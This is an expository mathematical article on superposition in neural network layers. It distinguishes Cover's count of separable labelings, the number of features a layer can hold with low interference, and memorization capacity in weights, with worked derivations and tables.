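# Separable labelings, features and memorized facts: three capacities in arguments about superposition

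## What is being counted when a layer is said to represent many features

In research on neural networks, superposition is the claim that a layer of a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (the numbers the layer computes). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to earlier studies of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which networks represent words. If the claim holds, a layer may have far more features than dimensions. How many more is a harder question, and answers to it draw on several theorems about "capacity" that concern different quantities.

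### Activations, features and readouts

A network processes an input, such as a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, and d is the layer's width. If the activations are used as coordinates, each input corresponds to a point in a space of d dimensions. A realistic width is 4,096, which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists for two of Alibaba's open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and *Less is Enough* (2026) gives for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another.

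A feature is a property of the input whose value the layer may encode, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does a mixture such as "cat plus car", which isn't what people looking for a network's concepts usually mean. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer. The definition affects the count because a looser one admits more features.

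Most work on superposition assumes that features correspond to directions. Each of m features has a direction $w_i$ in the space, and the layer's activation vector h is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the feature's current value $f_i$:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m .$$

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the same assumption formally and adds that the values are never negative and that at most k of them are nonzero on any one input. Features that meet this last condition are called k-sparse. Sparsity is plausible for language because any given word is unlikely to relate to Martin Luther King or be part of a description of music.

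The simplest way to recover a feature from a layer is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Applying a threshold to the sum gives a yes-or-no output and divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary. A network layer typically begins by computing such sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. When a researcher trains the weights, the readout is called a linear probe.

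Trouble starts when m exceeds d. Some directions must then overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up a share of the others. For directions of length one,

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j ,$$

where the sum on the right is the interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a small case, five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbours are active with value 1, reading off either returns 1.31, because directions 72° apart have an inner product of about 0.31.

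Interference can also destroy information outright. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors, representing red, green and blue as three directions 120° apart in a plane. A dark red made of one third red, with no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. Allowing at most two of the three primaries at once removes the ambiguity, but the code then cannot represent salmon or white.

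Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained networks to compress m artificial features into d dimensions and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction step takes a readout along each feature's direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, four features fit, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five fit, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

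A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features, is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. Take two features that occupy one neuron each and rotate both directions together by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and there are still only two features in two dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out in full the smallest case of superposition, which has a single activation and two features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU decoder estimates $f_1$ as ReLU(h) and $f_2$ as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder estimates $f_1$ as p + h/2.

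| True values (f₁, f₂) | Probability | Activation h | ReLU decoder's estimate of (f₁, f₂) | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | p + ½ |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | p − ½ |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |

The ReLU decoder errs only in the last row, when both features occur together and cancel. Its quality on each feature is the R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder accounts for; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The mean squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

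$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as the features become rarer. The linear decoder stays at exactly ½ for every p. Its errors in the two middle rows occur whenever exactly one feature is active, so making the features rarer shrinks the error and the variance by the same proportion.

Sharing the dimension also gives a smaller error than storing only one feature when p is below ½. Storing $f_1$ exactly and always guessing 0 for $f_2$ gives a total squared error of p, while the shared code with the ReLU decoder gives 2p². Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar problem, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing the two in opposite directions.

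The ceiling of ½ reflects a more general limit that Shi and colleagues derive. When m uncorrelated features have equal variance, the best linear readout of d dimensions leaves at least m − d features' worth of variance unexplained, so the average R² cannot exceed d/m, however sparse the features are. Linear readouts can still be useful under a different measure of error, so a feature count means little unless the decoder and the permitted error are specified. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from making them accessible to a linear readout, and finds that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when both are required. It requires each readout to stay within a fixed error on every sparse input. The two results are compatible because a rare feature has so little variance that small errors,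 spread over the many inputs where it is absent, can add up to more than that variance.

It is less settled how far this describes large models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model in which loss falls in inverse proportion to width. The fitted exponent was 0.91, against a predicted 1. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements treat individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as the features and look at the final matrix that scores the next token. They are evidence of crowding in that matrix and do not provide a feature count for a layer in the middle of the network.

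### Three questions about capacity

Suppose someone claims that a layer of width 4,096 represents a million features, and appeals to a theorem about capacity. The theorem could answer any of these questions:

- How many ways of labeling a given set of P inputs as positive or negative can a linear readout reproduce, if one may choose new weights for every labeling?
- How many features can the layer hold so that a stated decoder recovers each of them within a stated error?
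- How many arbitrary facts, meaning input-output pairs with no pattern to them, can the network's weights store?

| Quantity | What one counts | What stays fixed | Where the limit lies | Growth with width d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dichotomy capacity | Labelings (dichotomies) of P inputs that a linear readout can separate, or the P at which half of all labelings remain separable | The P points in activation space; the readout's weights are free | Activations | The threshold P is 2d, so it grows linearly |
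| Feature capacity | Features that the decoder recovers within the permitted error | The feature directions, the decoder, the error and the number k of features active at once | Activations | Up to exponential, for fixed k and fixed error |
| Memorization capacity | Arbitrary input-output pairs, or bits | The architecture and the precision of each weight; training sets the weights | Weights | With the number of weights, which is d² for a square matrix |

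The first row rests on a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give a large-width approximation in which the separable share of labelings passes through one half at P = 2d. The labelings don't have to mean anything. If someone labeled each of several thousand sentences by tossing a coin, the question would be whether some flat boundary separates the heads from the tails. Each labeling gets its own readout, so the readouts don't have to coexist.

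Feature capacity is more demanding in this respect. All m features share the layer, and the decoder has to work for every permitted combination of them, including untried ones. Combinations are also easy to mistake for features. In the ordering given by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. With 1,000 features of which at most two are active, there are 500,501 patterns, but a layer that keeps all of them distinct still represents 1,000 features.

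The weights limit how much a network can memorize. If every weight has b bits of precision, a d-by-d matrix has at most $2^{bd^2}$ possible settings, so it cannot store more than bd² bits, whatever the activations are. *Notes on Classification Capacities*, a working paper (Cover, 1965), already treated the information that a network of threshold devices can store as a separate problem. A network may also memorize a fact without representing it as a direction in any layer, so the number of stored facts need not equal the number of features.

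*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026) conflates the capacity for separable labelings with the capacity for features. The paper states Cover's threshold of 2d points, then lists "exponential capacity for linear separation" among the properties of high-dimensional space. It supports the exponential claim with the fact that exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions fit into d dimensions, but this fact about packing directions does not change Cover's threshold for labeling points.

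Getting from a number of directions to a number of recoverable features also requires a sparsity assumption and a decoder. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates an upper bound on the number of nearly perpendicular directions available in a language model, which features would have to share with the model's word embeddings. An upper bound is the right description, because the three color directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and some mixtures are still indistinguishable.

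### Seven capacities in one survey

The word is overloaded even within the literature on superposition. Shi and colleagues tabulate seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity. In the letters used above, they are:

| Quantity in the survey | Definition or bound | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | m/d | The number of candidate directions per dimension |
| Fractional dimension of a feature (the survey's "feature capacity") | $C_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^4 / \sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$; the $C_i$ sum to at most d | How features divide up the dimensions |
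| Welch bound | For unit-length directions, the largest overlap is at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$ | The worst interference between any two features |
| Linear-access width | A width of order k² log m suffices, at fixed error | Recovery of every k-sparse input by one linear map |
| Sparse-recovery width | A width of order k log(m/k) suffices, with a suitable encoder | Recovery by a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation |
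| Information-theoretic capacity | At most d log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits, for activations between −R and R with resolution δ | The number of distinguishable messages |
| Computational capacity | At most order d²/log d outputs, for certain families of Boolean tasks at fixed depth and precision | The functions a network can be set to compute |

Some of these quantities are counts, some are widths, and one, the fractional dimension, is a share. The fractional dimension is the most likely to mislead, because Scherlis and co-authors named it "feature capacity" although it describes one feature at a time. Each of the two opposed features in the single-activation example has a fractional dimension of ½, and each feature in the pentagon has ⅖. These fractions depend only on the features' directions, not on whether the decoder succeeds.

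The table omits both the number of separable labelings and the memorization of arbitrary facts. Information-theoretic capacity is measured in bits, as memorization often is, but those bits measure how many messages a layer's activations can distinguish on one input. Computational capacity is closer to memorization, because the argument for it is based on the number of bits the weights need to specify which functions the network computes.

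## How many labelings of a set of inputs one linear readout can separate

The activations of P inputs at a layer of width d form P points in d-dimensional space. There are $2^P$ ways to label these points positive or negative. A linear readout with weights w reproduces a labeling if w · x is above zero for every positive point x and below zero for every negative one. Its flat boundary, where w · x = 0, is a hyperplane through the origin. Cover's theorem gives the number of labelings that some w reproduces.

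### General position and the formula

The theorem applies to points in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). In the plane, this rules out two points on the same line through the origin. In three dimensions, it also rules out three points on the same plane through the origin. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues call the condition weak in *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), because points chosen at random from a sphere satisfy it with probability 1. They also give the example of points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, but because two such points can coincide, the probability only approaches 1 as the width grows.

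For P points in general position in d dimensions, the number of separable labelings is

$$C(P,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{P-1}{i},$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose i items from P − 1, and is zero if i is larger than P − 1. The formula depends on how many points there are but not on where they lie. When P is at most d, the sum includes every nonzero coefficient and the result is $2^P$, so a readout can reproduce every labeling.

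Many readouts add a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum, so their boundary does not have to pass through the origin. If every point is given an extra coordinate equal to 1, the weight on that coordinate acts as the bias. A readout with a bias on d activations can therefore be treated as one without a bias in d + 1 dimensions.

The formula can be checked by hand for a linear readout with a bias on the four corners of a square. Here P = 4 and d = 3, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. Two of the 14 give every corner the same label, eight separate one corner from the other three, and four separate two opposite sides. The remaining two labelings, XOR ("exactly one of the two coordinates is 1") and its complement, put one diagonal pair on the positive side and the other on the negative side. No linear readout can produce them. The scores at each pair of opposite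 corners add up to twice the score at the center, so the two sums are equal, but these labelings require one sum to be positive and the other negative.

If one of the four points moves inside the triangle formed by the other three, a readout can still separate 14 labelings, but the ones it cannot separate change. It can now separate any two points from the other two, but it can no longer separate the inner point from the outer three.

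### Adding one point at a time

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) clearly explains Cover's proof, which adds points one by one. When a new point joins a separable labeling of P points, the question is whether it can take either label or only one.

Suppose the new point can take either label while the old points keep theirs. Then two sets of weights reproduce the old labeling, one giving the new point a positive score and the other a negative score. Some weighted average of the two gives the new point a score of zero. This average still reproduces the old labeling, because an average of two positive scores is positive and an average of two negative scores is negative. So the new point can take either label only if a boundary that separates the old points can pass through it. The converse also holds, since such a boundary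 can tilt slightly to either side of the new point without crossing any old point.

So each old labeling yields two new ones if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and one if it can't. The total is C(P, d) plus the number of old labelings that leave the new point free. To count those, note that the weights must satisfy w · x = 0 for the new point x, which leaves them d − 1 dimensions in which to vary. Only the part of each old point perpendicular to x then affects its score. The problem has become one of separating P points in d − 1 dimensions, and the points remain in general position there. This gives the recurrence

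$$C(P+1,d) = C(P,d) + C(P,d-1).$$

The first term counts every old labeling once, and the second adds one for each old labeling that can be extended with either label for the new point. The starting values are C(1, d) = 2, because a single point can take either label, and C(P, 0) = 0.

| Points P | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
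| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 128 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 256 |

From the second row on, each entry is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one, with zeros to the left of the first column. The closed formula comes from tracing an entry back to the top row in P − 1 steps, each of which either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. The binomial coefficient in the formula is the number of routes that lower the dimension i times. Each route contributes 2 if at least one dimension is left at the end and 0 otherwise, so i runs from 0 to d − 1.

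### Why half the labelings remain at P = 2d

In the table, exactly half of all labelings are separable when P = 2d, for each d from 1 to 4. At P = 2d, Cover's formula adds up the first d of the 2d binomial coefficients for choosing from 2d − 1 items. The list of coefficients reads the same in both directions, so the first d add up to exactly half of the total.

With d = 5, a readout can reproduce 512 of the 1,024 labelings of 10 points. With 20 points, it can reproduce 10,072 of 1,048,576, or just under 1%. Doubling the number of points multiplies the number of separable labelings by almost 20 and the number of possible labelings by 1,024.

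The change becomes more abrupt as the width d increases. Dividing the formula by $2^P$ gives the share of labelings that are separable, which equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. The expected number of heads is about P/2, which reaches d when P is close to 2d. The typical deviation is about √P/2, so it shrinks relative to P as P grows. For d = 5, going from 8 inputs to 12 lowers the separable share from 77% to 27%. For the layer of width 4,096, the threshold is 8,192 inputs (8,194 with a bias), and the share falls from about 98% at 8,000 inputs to about 1% at 8,400. At 10,000 it is less than one in $10^{70}$.

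Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) state in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* that, as the width d grows, the probability that a random labeling is separable approaches 1 if P is any fixed percentage below 2d, and 0 if P is any fixed percentage above it. They contrast this threshold with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure in learning theory, which is the largest P for which at least one set of P points has all its labelings separable. For a linear readout without a bias, the VC dimension is d. The layer of width 4,096 can therefore have every labeling separable for up to 4,096 inputs, and nearly every labeling separable for up to almost 8,192.

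Elizabeth Gardner derived the same factor of 2 in 1988, using methods from statistical physics. She calculated the volume of weight vectors that fit P random labels and found that this volume shrinks to zero as P/d approaches 2. If every score must clear zero by a given margin, fewer weight vectors fit and the threshold falls below 2.

The points may come from any nonlinear computation, including all the earlier layers of a network. For a given number of points, the number of separable labelings depends on the width of the layer where the readout sits and on whether the activations there are in general position. A network's design can prevent general position. Häberle and Bölcskei studied scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with filters chosen in advance, and found that some have a low threshold because their outputs do not span the available dimensions. Pooling, which condenses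 neighboring values into one, generally lowered the threshold.

### Labels that follow the structure of the data

The threshold of 8,192 applies to a typical labeling assigned by coin toss and does not limit any particular property. If a layer encodes "is in French" along one direction, with a clean gap between French and other text, a linear readout can separate the two for millions of inputs. A readout can also fail far below the threshold, as it does on the XOR labeling of four inputs at the corners of a square.

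Labels that people care about usually give similar inputs the same label. Rotondo and colleagues built this into the count by arranging the inputs in pairs, such as two views of one object, and admitting only labelings that treat both members of a pair alike. P pairs then have $2^P$ admissible labelings. Let θ be the angle, in radians, between the members of a pair. A random boundary through the origin leaves both members on the same side with probability Ψ = 1 − θ/π. Averaged over all positions and orientations of the pairs, the number of admissible labelings that a readout can separate follows

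$$C(P+1,d) = \Psi\,C(P,d) + C(P,d-1) + (1-\Psi)\,C(P,d-2).$$

If the two members of each pair coincide, Ψ = 1 and the recurrence reduces to Cover's. In general, half of the admissible labelings remain separable at about 2d/(3 − 2Ψ) pairs. For a layer of width 4,096, this is 4,096 pairs when the members are at right angles and about 6,365 pairs when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. Those 6,365 pairs contain about 12,730 inputs, more than Cover's 8,192, but have only 6,365 independent labels. Rotondo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random pairs in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, and the share of labelings that the classifiers could fit matched the prediction.

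Structure of this kind also changes how many labelings are separable far beyond the threshold. For single points in general position, the number of separable labelings keeps growing as points are added, although the fraction of all labelings that are separable falls toward zero. Pastore and colleagues found that for structured data the number rises and then falls. Each new pair adds a line segment that the boundary must not cut, and eventually no boundary can avoid them all. They analyze a required margin in the same way, by separating balls instead of points.

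*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to image classifiers, treating all of a network's activations for one category as a single object. Its capacity measure is the number of categories divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them under random labels. Capacity increases when the objects become smaller or vary along fewer dimensions. Although the paper is about feature learning, this measure does not count features.

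### Activations that are not in general position

A single sum relation among the points can reduce the number of separable labelings below Cover's count. Suppose three points in three dimensions are linearly independent and a fourth is the sum of the first two. Four points in general position would have 14 separable labelings. Here, if the first two points both have positive scores, the fourth must too, and likewise for negative scores. This rules out four of the 16 possible labelings and leaves 12. We should expect such sums if activations are built from feature directions, so they matter when applying Cover's theorem to on/off patterns of features.

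The loss can be much larger. If all the points lie on the two axes of the plane, with some on each, a readout can reproduce only four labelings, however many points there are. The sign of each weight determines the labels on one axis, giving every point on the positive half one label and every point on the negative half the opposite label.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) derives bounds on the number of separable labelings for any set of points that excludes the origin. Let r be the number of dimensions that the points span, and let s be the largest number for which every set of s points is linearly independent. If s equals r, the number of separable labelings is C(P, r). Otherwise, this number lies strictly between C(P, s) and C(P, r). In the example with the sum, s = 2 and r = 3, and the count of 12 lies between 8 and 14.

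Häberle and Bölcskei then consider sparse data, in which every point is a weighted sum of at most k vectors from a fixed list. The list may contain more than d vectors, as long as any k of them are linearly independent. Activations built from features have this form if at most k features are active on each input. Häberle and Bölcskei define the threshold as the largest P at which at least half of the labelings are separable for almost every set of P points. The threshold is 2d for points in general position but 2k for sparse data. For a layer of width 4,096 with 50 active features, it falls from 8,192 inputs to 100.

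The figure of 2k describes the worst arrangement, in which the same k features are active on every input and all the points share one k-dimensional subspace. Inputs that use different features can do better. Take eight points in four dimensions, each with two active features:

| Arrangement of the eight points | Separable labelings, of 256 |
|---|---|
| All eight use the same two features | C(8, 2) = 16 |
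| Four use one pair of features, and four use a separate pair | C(4, 2)² = 64 |
| General position, for comparison | C(8, 4) = 128 |

In the middle row, the readout has separate weights for the two planes, so it can combine any separable labeling of the first four points with any separable labeling of the other four. A language model's inputs presumably resemble this case more than the first, since different texts activate different features. The exact count depends on how many inputs fall in each subspace.

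The threshold can stay high even when the data are low-dimensional. Häberle and Bölcskei show that the threshold equals twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible portion of the data. A one-dimensional curve can bend through every dimension of the space. On the curve (1, t, t², …, $t^{d-1}$), for example, any d distinct points are linearly independent, so Cover's full count applies and the threshold is still 2d. Finding that a layer's activations vary along only a few degrees of freedom therefore doesn't imply a low threshold unless the activations also lie close to a few flat subspaces.

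### One readout for each labeling

Each labeling needs its own readout, so the 512 separable labelings of 10 points in five dimensions require 512 different weight vectors. Several independent random labelings are less likely to all be separable than a single one is. At P = 2d, a labeling chosen by coin tosses has an even chance of being separable, so the chance that ten independent ones are all separable is one in 1,024. At 8,000 inputs and width 4,096, about 98% of labelings are separable, but the chance that 100 independent ones are all separable is only about one in five.

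A probe that correctly labels P inputs may also determine little about the label of the next one. The recurrence implies that a share C(P, d − 1)/C(P, d) of separable labelings leave a new point free to take either label. Häberle and Bölcskei, following Cover, report that in the limit of large width this share is 1 up to P = 2d and then falls as 1/(P/d − 1). At width 4,096, about half of the separable labelings of 12,288 inputs therefore leave the label of a further input undetermined.

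The formula for C(P, d) does not include the number of features m, the number k active at once, or the interference between features. Cover's test also requires only that the readout's scores have the correct sign, so a labeling can count as separable even if a slight disturbance from another feature would reverse some of its labels.

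## How many nearly independent features a layer can hold

How many features a layer can hold depends largely on interference, and therefore on how small the overlaps between feature directions can be. The coherence μ of a set of unit-length directions is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. It is 0 if all the directions are at right angles to each other and 1 if two features share a direction.

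### Packing random directions

Choosing directions at random is a good way to keep coherence low. One way to do this is to set each of a direction's d coordinates to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin toss, which gives every direction length one. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. At width 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

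Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms strays far from its average. For one pair of directions it gives

$$\Pr\left(|w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \mu\right) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them overlaps by μ or more is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair, so a set of m directions with coherence below μ exists. Solving for m gives

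$$m = e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

| Width d | Permitted overlap μ | μ in standard deviations | Directions guaranteed, $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 768 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 28,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of directions is very sensitive to the permitted overlap μ. Doubling μ raises the number to the fourth power, from 28,000 to 6 × 10¹⁷ at width 4,096.

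At width 768 and μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees only seven directions, although 768 directions at right angles fit. The formula gives the number that random choice is sure to achieve, not the maximum. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036, so any sizable random collection will include some pairs above 0.1. At width 4,096, the formula guarantees more than 4,096 directions only if μ is above about 0.09, and it guarantees a million when μ is about 0.116.

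Elhage and colleagues motivated superposition partly by noting that exp(n) almost orthogonal vectors fit in n dimensions. This expression describes how the count grows with width at a fixed overlap, but it omits the factor μ²/4 in the exponent, which is 1/400 at μ = 0.1. Without that factor, it gives about $10^{1779}$ directions at width 4,096 instead of about 28,000. The growth is still exponential, so doubling the width to 8,192 squares the count to about 780 million.

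### Limits on packing

The Welch bound gives an overlap that no arrangement can avoid. Put the inner products of all pairs of directions in an m-by-m matrix, the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squares of the matrix's entries add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues, and this total is smallest, at m²/d, when d eigenvalues share the sum equally. Subtracting the m diagonal entries leaves

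$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{m(m-d)}{d}.$$

Dividing by the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The largest overlap is at least the square root of the average, so

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}} .$$

The pentagon meets the first bound exactly, with a total of 7.5, but its largest overlap is 0.81, above the second bound's minimum of 0.61. Three directions 120° apart in a plane meet both bounds, because every pair overlaps by exactly ½.

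For a million features at width 4,096, the Welch bound is 0.0156, far below the 0.116 that random choice guarantees. The bound never rises above $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64 at this width, so it doesn't limit the number of features once the allowed overlap reaches that value. A theorem of Noga Alon does give a limit. It states that if an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)), for η between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and ½. The Gram matrix of the m feature directions has rank at most d, so log m is at most of order dμ² log(1/μ). Random directions achieve a log m of dμ²/4, so a better arrangement could increase log m by at most a factor of order log(1/μ).

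The Welch bound on average squared interference also holds for linear readouts that don't point along the features' own directions, as long as each one returns 1 when its own feature is active alone with value 1. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a short proof in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. With the best readouts, random directions came within 0.05% of the bound at every size they tested, so closeness to the bound is poor evidence that training has arranged the features well. Even repeating one set of d perpendicular directions several times meets the bound exactly, although no decoder can tell apart features that share a direction.

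The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Elhage and colleagues cite for their claim, concerns distances. It states that a linear map can take any n points into a space with a number of dimensions of order log n / ε² while changing every squared distance between them by a factor of at most 1 ± ε. To get nearly perpendicular directions from it, apply the map to m perpendicular unit vectors and the origin. The vectors keep lengths close to 1, and the squared distance between any two stays close to 2. Since

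$$2\,u \cdot v = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u - v\rVert^2,$$

their inner products stay within 2ε of zero. The ε in the lemma is thus an error in squared distance, and treating it as the overlap itself gives slightly wrong numbers.

### Directions that cancel

Small overlaps between pairs of features do not guarantee that a decoder can recover several features at once, as in the earlier example of three color directions 120° apart. Shi and colleagues note that when only one of these features is active, with value t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, so a ReLU recovers it exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so when all three features are equally active, the activations are the same as when none is active.

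In general, two patterns of feature values f and f′ produce the same activations if

$$\sum_i (f_i - f'_i)\, w_i = 0 .$$

If two patterns each have at most k nonzero values, their difference has at most 2k. Two different patterns therefore never map to the same activation vector if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. This requires the layer's width d to be at least 2k, but it places no limit on the number of features m. Directions in general position meet the condition for every k up to d/2, so a layer of width 4,096 allows up to 2,048 active features at once.

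That result has little practical use because it assumes unlimited precision. In a crowded set, two quite different patterns may produce nearly identical activations.

### One linear readout for every feature

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out the width that linear readouts need. Each feature i has a direction $w_i$ and a readout $v_i$, which may point elsewhere. At most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The paper requires

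$$|v_i \cdot h - f_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature and every such input. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log m suffices, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The upper bound follows from packing. Let each readout point along its feature's direction. Every active feature then adds at most μ to the other readouts, so the total interference is below kμ, and it's enough to have μ = ε/k. Putting this into the packing formula gives

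$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor k² appears because the permitted overlap must shrink in proportion to 1/k, and packing depends on its square.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because a readout only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features. The feature directions themselves may overlap heavily. Suppose we start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, a and b, and set

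$$w_i = c_i + 3a, \qquad v_i = c_i + 3b .$$

Any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readouts. Each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to its readout, with a cosine of about 0.1. But $v_i \cdot w_j$ is still near 1 when i = j and near 0 otherwise, so the readouts work if the original overlaps were small enough. Linear recovery therefore does not require low coherence among the feature directions either. The paper shows that such arrangements are impossible if all the directions and readouts must have length close to 1.

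The proof of the lower bound assumes that the layer is narrower than claimed and finds an input on which some readout fails:

1. Put the inner products $v_i \cdot w_j$ in an m-by-m matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1, since each feature has to read correctly when it is active alone.
2. Apply Alon's theorem to groups of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, every such group contains an interfering pair, in which one feature adds more than ε/k to the other's readout. (Applying the theorem once to the whole matrix would find only a single pair.)
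3. Draw a graph with the features as points and a line between each interfering pair. Every group of this size contains a line, and Turán's theorem implies that such a graph has many lines. There are enough for at least one readout to pick up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. Activate those k features and leave the readout's own feature off. The readout should be within ε of zero, but its size exceeds k × ε/k = ε.

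Many features are either present or absent, so their readouts only have to land on the correct side of a threshold. The paper shows that the same lower bound on width applies to this easier task as long as k is below $\sqrt{m}$. If each readout is scaled so that its own feature contributes 1, the threshold must lie between 0, the score of an empty input, and 1, the score when only that feature is active. If the layer is too narrow, the graph argument finds k other features whose contributions to one readout all have the same sign and are each larger than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. If the contributions are positive, activating all k pushes the score of an absent feature above 1. If they are negative, activating k − 1 of them together with the readout's own feature pulls the score below 0. In both cases, the score is on the wrong side of every threshold between 0 and 1.

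Adding a bias or an increasing activation function doesn't help. A bias only moves the threshold, and an increasing activation function keeps scores in the same order, so any cutoff on its output corresponds to a cutoff on the weighted sum. The lower bound does not cover decoders with a second layer, a case the paper leaves open.

### Searching for a sparse explanation

A linear readout uses the same weights whichever features are active. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, drops this restriction. Its best-known decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. It solves a new optimization problem for every input. A classical result from the 2000s is that with suitable directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse pattern exactly.

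With the three directions at 120°, adding the same number t to all three features leaves the activations unchanged. Among the candidates that give the same activations, this decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the true values are (1, 0, 0), the candidates are (1 + t, t, t), and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which is correct. If the true values are (1, 1, 0), then t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), whose sum of absolute values is 1 instead of 2, so the decoder returns the wrong answer. Ruling out negative values fixes this case.

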